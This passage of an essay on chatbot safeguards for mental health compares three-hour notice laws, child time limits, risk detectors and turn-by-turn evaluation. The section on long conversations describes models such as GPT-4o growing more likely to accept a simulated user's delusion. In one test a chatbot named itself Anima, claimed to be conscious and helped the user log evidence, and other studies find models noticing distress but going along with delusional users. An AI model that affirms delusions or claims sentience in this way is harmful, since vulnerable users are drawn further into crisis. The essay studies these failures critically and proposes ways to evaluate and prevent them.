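- People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.
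- Some people who get emotional support from a chatbot are also saddened that it is not a person.

These findings weaken Bores's argument because they suggest that people don't become attached by forgetting that they are talking to an AI. The findings do not show what happens when a notice appears.

The rest of the argument is conjecture. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a notice could make isolated people feel more alone, and in the most extreme cases could encourage suicidal thoughts by reminding someone that they can't reach their companion in this world. On the second possibility, they cite a young person's final message before suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message doesn't show that a notice caused that wish. They think notices are riskiest for people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, and less risky in less emotional conversations. They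 call for research into when to send notices and when to pause them.

The wording of New York's notice may also fail to address one of the beliefs that worry clinicians. Some users become convinced that a chatbot has turned into a conscious being. These users already agree that it is not human, so the notice doesn't contradict their belief. SB 1119 addresses this belief more directly by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from claiming to be sentient or conscious when talking to children.

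### Evidence from phones

No published trial seems to have measured how break reminders or "not human" notices affect chatbot users. The nearest evidence comes from research on phone use. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) describes a three-week experiment with an app that notified 16 volunteers about their phone use. They used their phones significantly less than usual when the notifications were on, and most had misjudged their own use beforehand. The sample was small and the volunteers were compared with their own usual habits, so some of the drop could come from novelty or from knowing that researchers were watching.

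In *Designing for the Moment*, Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues (2026) sent 22 people prompts to do a one-minute healthy activity, such as stretching. The software had no information about what people were doing when it sent a prompt. Over 14 days, people reported completing 82.5% of the prompts, but some still found them disruptive, and prompts about mental well-being failed when people had no attention to spare. Everyone in the study had wanted to make small changes to their lifestyle, which may not be true of a teenager absorbed in a chat at eleven at night.

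Whether someone wants to stop may matter more than how long a session has lasted. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) collected 5,772 phone sessions from 37 people and defined problematic use as use that people want to end but can't. Interruptions triggered by behavior, such as opening a certain app, can disrupt use that someone needs, and those triggered by a prediction that someone wants to stop can interrupt people who were about to stop anyway. Interrupting everyone after three hours has both problems. The study explored using machine learning to predict the gap between wanting to stop and stopping, but it didn't test an intervention.

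A trial of interruptions to chatbot conversations would need different measures from most research on interruptions. A short resumption lag (the time someone takes to return to a task) is a good result when a warning interrupts work on a budget, but when a break reminder interrupts a four-hour chat, the best result may be that the person doesn't resume until the next day. Researchers could randomly assign adults to get a break reminder, a "not human" notice or nothing, then record when they stopped chatting, how they slept and how lonely they felt the next day.

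### How chatbots change over a long conversation

One argument for a clock is that long conversations can make the chatbot itself less safe. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models responded as a delusional conversation built up.

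A researcher played Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. Nicholls and colleagues gave each model they tested none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's replies as the model's own. They then sent a worrying message, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication or to cut off family. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behavior, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

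| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No reliable change; already the riskiest with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With no history, it told Lee that it had no consciousness or emotions, but with the full history it claimed to be an emergent mind. The same history gave the two safer models more evidence that Lee was unwell, and they intervened more strongly. They often admitted to earlier mistakes, which another model had made, so that Lee would not feel betrayed when they changed course.

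The experiment used one invented user and usually collected one reply per message, and the raters knew how much history each model had seen. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the experiment for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism seems too strong, since Lee's chatbot claimed to be conscious and several test messages were about his relationship with it.

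Later evidence gives a better reason not to assume that newer models grow safer with context. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from harmful conversations. According to the Stanford page about the test, the model's delusional behavior increased with context. The earlier GPT-5.2 Instant had improved with context in the other experiment. Together, the two tests show that a good result with one long conversation may not carry over to another. They used different conversations and measures, so they don't establish that OpenAI's models got worse.

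A three-hour clock is also a poor match for this kind of drift, which depends on how much a chatbot has read. At one turn a minute, Lee would have reached turn 116, when GPT-4o was at its riskiest, in just under two hours. The first compulsory reminder during the chat would have come about an hour later. Someone who talks for two hours every morning and two every night may never get one, even if the chatbot remembers all the earlier sessions.

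### Detecting risk that builds up

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT looks for risk that emerges over several messages. A request that seems ordinary by itself may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognize this and respond by calming the conversation, withholding harmful details or directing the person to help.

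To connect separate conversations, another model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. It reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test cases:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
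| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not give. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of responses or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also gave no rate of false alarms, though in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone in a later conversation because of something they never said.

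California's new default settings for children will turn off chatbots' memory of earlier conversations. The law exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so operators could probably still use notes of this kind.

Neither OpenAI's update nor the crisis rules in SB 243 and New York's law deal with delusions without talk of suicide or violence, so Lee's early conversations might not have triggered any intervention.

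A chatbot may also recognise distress without responding to it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which simulated users became more distressed, with and without delusional beliefs. Models recognised distress about equally well in both. When distress was mild, they were somewhat more likely to intervene if the user was also delusional. But when it became more serious, two smaller open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, intervened far less often with delusional users. A company's chatbot could therefore score well on detecting distress and still go along with the user.

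### Eight missed days and one false alarm

Kim (2026), in *SLIP & ETHICS*, describes a Korean journaling app that chooses between no response, a soft response and a hard response. A soft response is a gentle question, such as whether the writer is "sleeping well and taking breaks". A hard response shows crisis resources and alerts the company's staff.

The software first scores each diary entry from 1 to 5 for emotional intensity and for the energy of the narrative. It then looks for signs such as hopelessness or self-harm. A second model can cancel a response if high energy looks like healthy absorption in a project. Finally, the software checks the past week and gives a hard response if there were three days in a row with at least a soft one.

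Ten people wrote 68 entries over ten weeks. The app's responses were switched on for 36 of these entries. Four got a soft response, none got a hard one, and the other 32 got no response. Kim takes this as a sign that the app rarely interrupts people needlessly. The results provide little evidence about whether the app catches crises, because there may not have been any. The study also did not measure whether the soft responses helped.

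One happy entry set off a false crisis alert. It contained a Korean phrase meaning "according to one's philosophy", and part of that phrase spells the word for "abuse". A second check cancelled the alert because the entry was cheerful.

Kim tested rarer situations with invented diaries. In one, the writer spent eight days sleeping two to four hours a night, made impulsive purchases of more than $1,500 and stopped taking medication. The app did nothing on any of those days, partly because the writer sounded happy. It gave a hard response only on day 20, after the writer's mood had crashed. The weekly check could not help because it counts earlier responses, and there had been none.

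Kim then told the software to look for little sleep, grandiose plans and impulsive spending. With these additions, GPT-5 caught six of the eight days and raised no false alarms on ten entries by a healthy, energetic writer. GPT-5-mini caught five and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4o-mini caught none. Better models seem to help. But Kim chose the new signs after seeing what the app had missed and tested them on the same entries, so they would probably work less well on a new diary. A three-hour clock would probably have missed this writer too, because a diary entry rarely takes that long.

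### Scoring when a chatbot steps in

Most safety tests would not reveal that a response came too late. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that tests of chatbots' effects on mental health put too much weight on single replies, often the last one. They propose scoring whole conversations turn by turn, including when a chatbot first intervenes and whether it keeps doing so.

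Suppose a test conversation has 12 turns and the user is clearly at risk from turn 4 onwards. Three invented chatbots all suggest a crisis line in their last reply:

| Chatbot | Turns with an intervention | Last reply | Delay | Risky turns with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 12 | Safe | None | 9 of 9 |
| B | 12 only | Safe | 8 turns | 1 of 9 |
| C | 4, 5 and 12 | Safe | None | 3 of 9 |

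A, B and C score the same on a test of the last reply. B differs from the other two in its delay. C differs from A in persistence, because C noticed the danger but then went back to chatting normally for six turns.

These two scores would also reward a chatbot that mentions a crisis line in every reply from the first turn. A fair test would therefore need to count interventions before turn 4 and in harmless conversations. Morrin and colleagues warn that too many interruptions could drive users away.

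Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) built psychosis-bench, a test that comes close to the proposal. Au Yeung is also one of Morrin's co-authors. The test runs 12-turn scenarios and tracks whether a model confirms delusions, enables harm and offers safety interventions as each scenario unfolds. Harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so Morrin and colleagues want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

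A transcript can't reliably show someone's state of mind. Two people may write similar things when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. One proposal is to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against them and how strongly they want to continue, then follow up on their sleep and behavior. These measurements would help show whether an intervention made a difference, since even a well-timed one might not.

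### Using the clock to decide when to look

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the errors of the two triggers compare. Nicholls and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 700 in a million, show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Suppose that 50,000 of the million users chat for three hours without stopping, including 210 of the 700, and that a detector flags 90% of people at risk and 1% of everyone else.

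| | Three-hour clock | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| People interrupted | 50,000 | 10,623 |
| People at risk who are interrupted | 210 | 630 |
| People at risk who are missed | 490 | 70 |

In this example, 30% of people at risk chat for three hours, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some link between length and risk is plausible. Stanford researchers found in real chat logs that conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. But an interruption at three hours would still miss the 70% of people at risk who stop sooner.

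The detector does better on every row, but about 94% of its alarms are false, so its first response to weak evidence should be something a healthy person wouldn't mind, such as Kim's question about sleep. A clear statement that someone wants to die needs an immediate offer of help. The detector's advantage also depends on the invented 90%. If it missed happy-sounding mania, as Kim's app did at first, a clock might be the only thing that interrupted some of these people.

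The two triggers can work together if the clock schedules checks for risk as well as interruptions. For example, a separate model could review the whole conversation every 50 messages, and the system would alert the user only if the review found signs of risk. These reviews can be too slow to run on every message. In Kim's test, GPT-5 took 75 seconds per entry, compared with three for the smallest model. A reviewer that has not been playing Anima for two hours may also be more likely to flag problems with Anima's claims, though nobody seems to have tested this.

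Compulsory notices can be better timed too. Both states require one "at least every three hours", so an operator can send it early but not late. This resembles bounded deferral, with the law setting the deadline. If the manager's son finishes a chapter of his story after two hours and forty minutes, the software could show the reminder then instead of twenty minutes later, when he may be in the middle of a sentence.

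The one-hour limit for children will be harder to combine with a response to risk. A limit ends the session whatever the conversation is about, and SB 1119's time-limit provision makes no exception for a crisis. Morrin and colleagues cite research on crisis lines suggesting that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt someone's recovery. If the manager's son says at 8:55 that he wants to die, the software should connect him to a helpline before his hour ends at nine.
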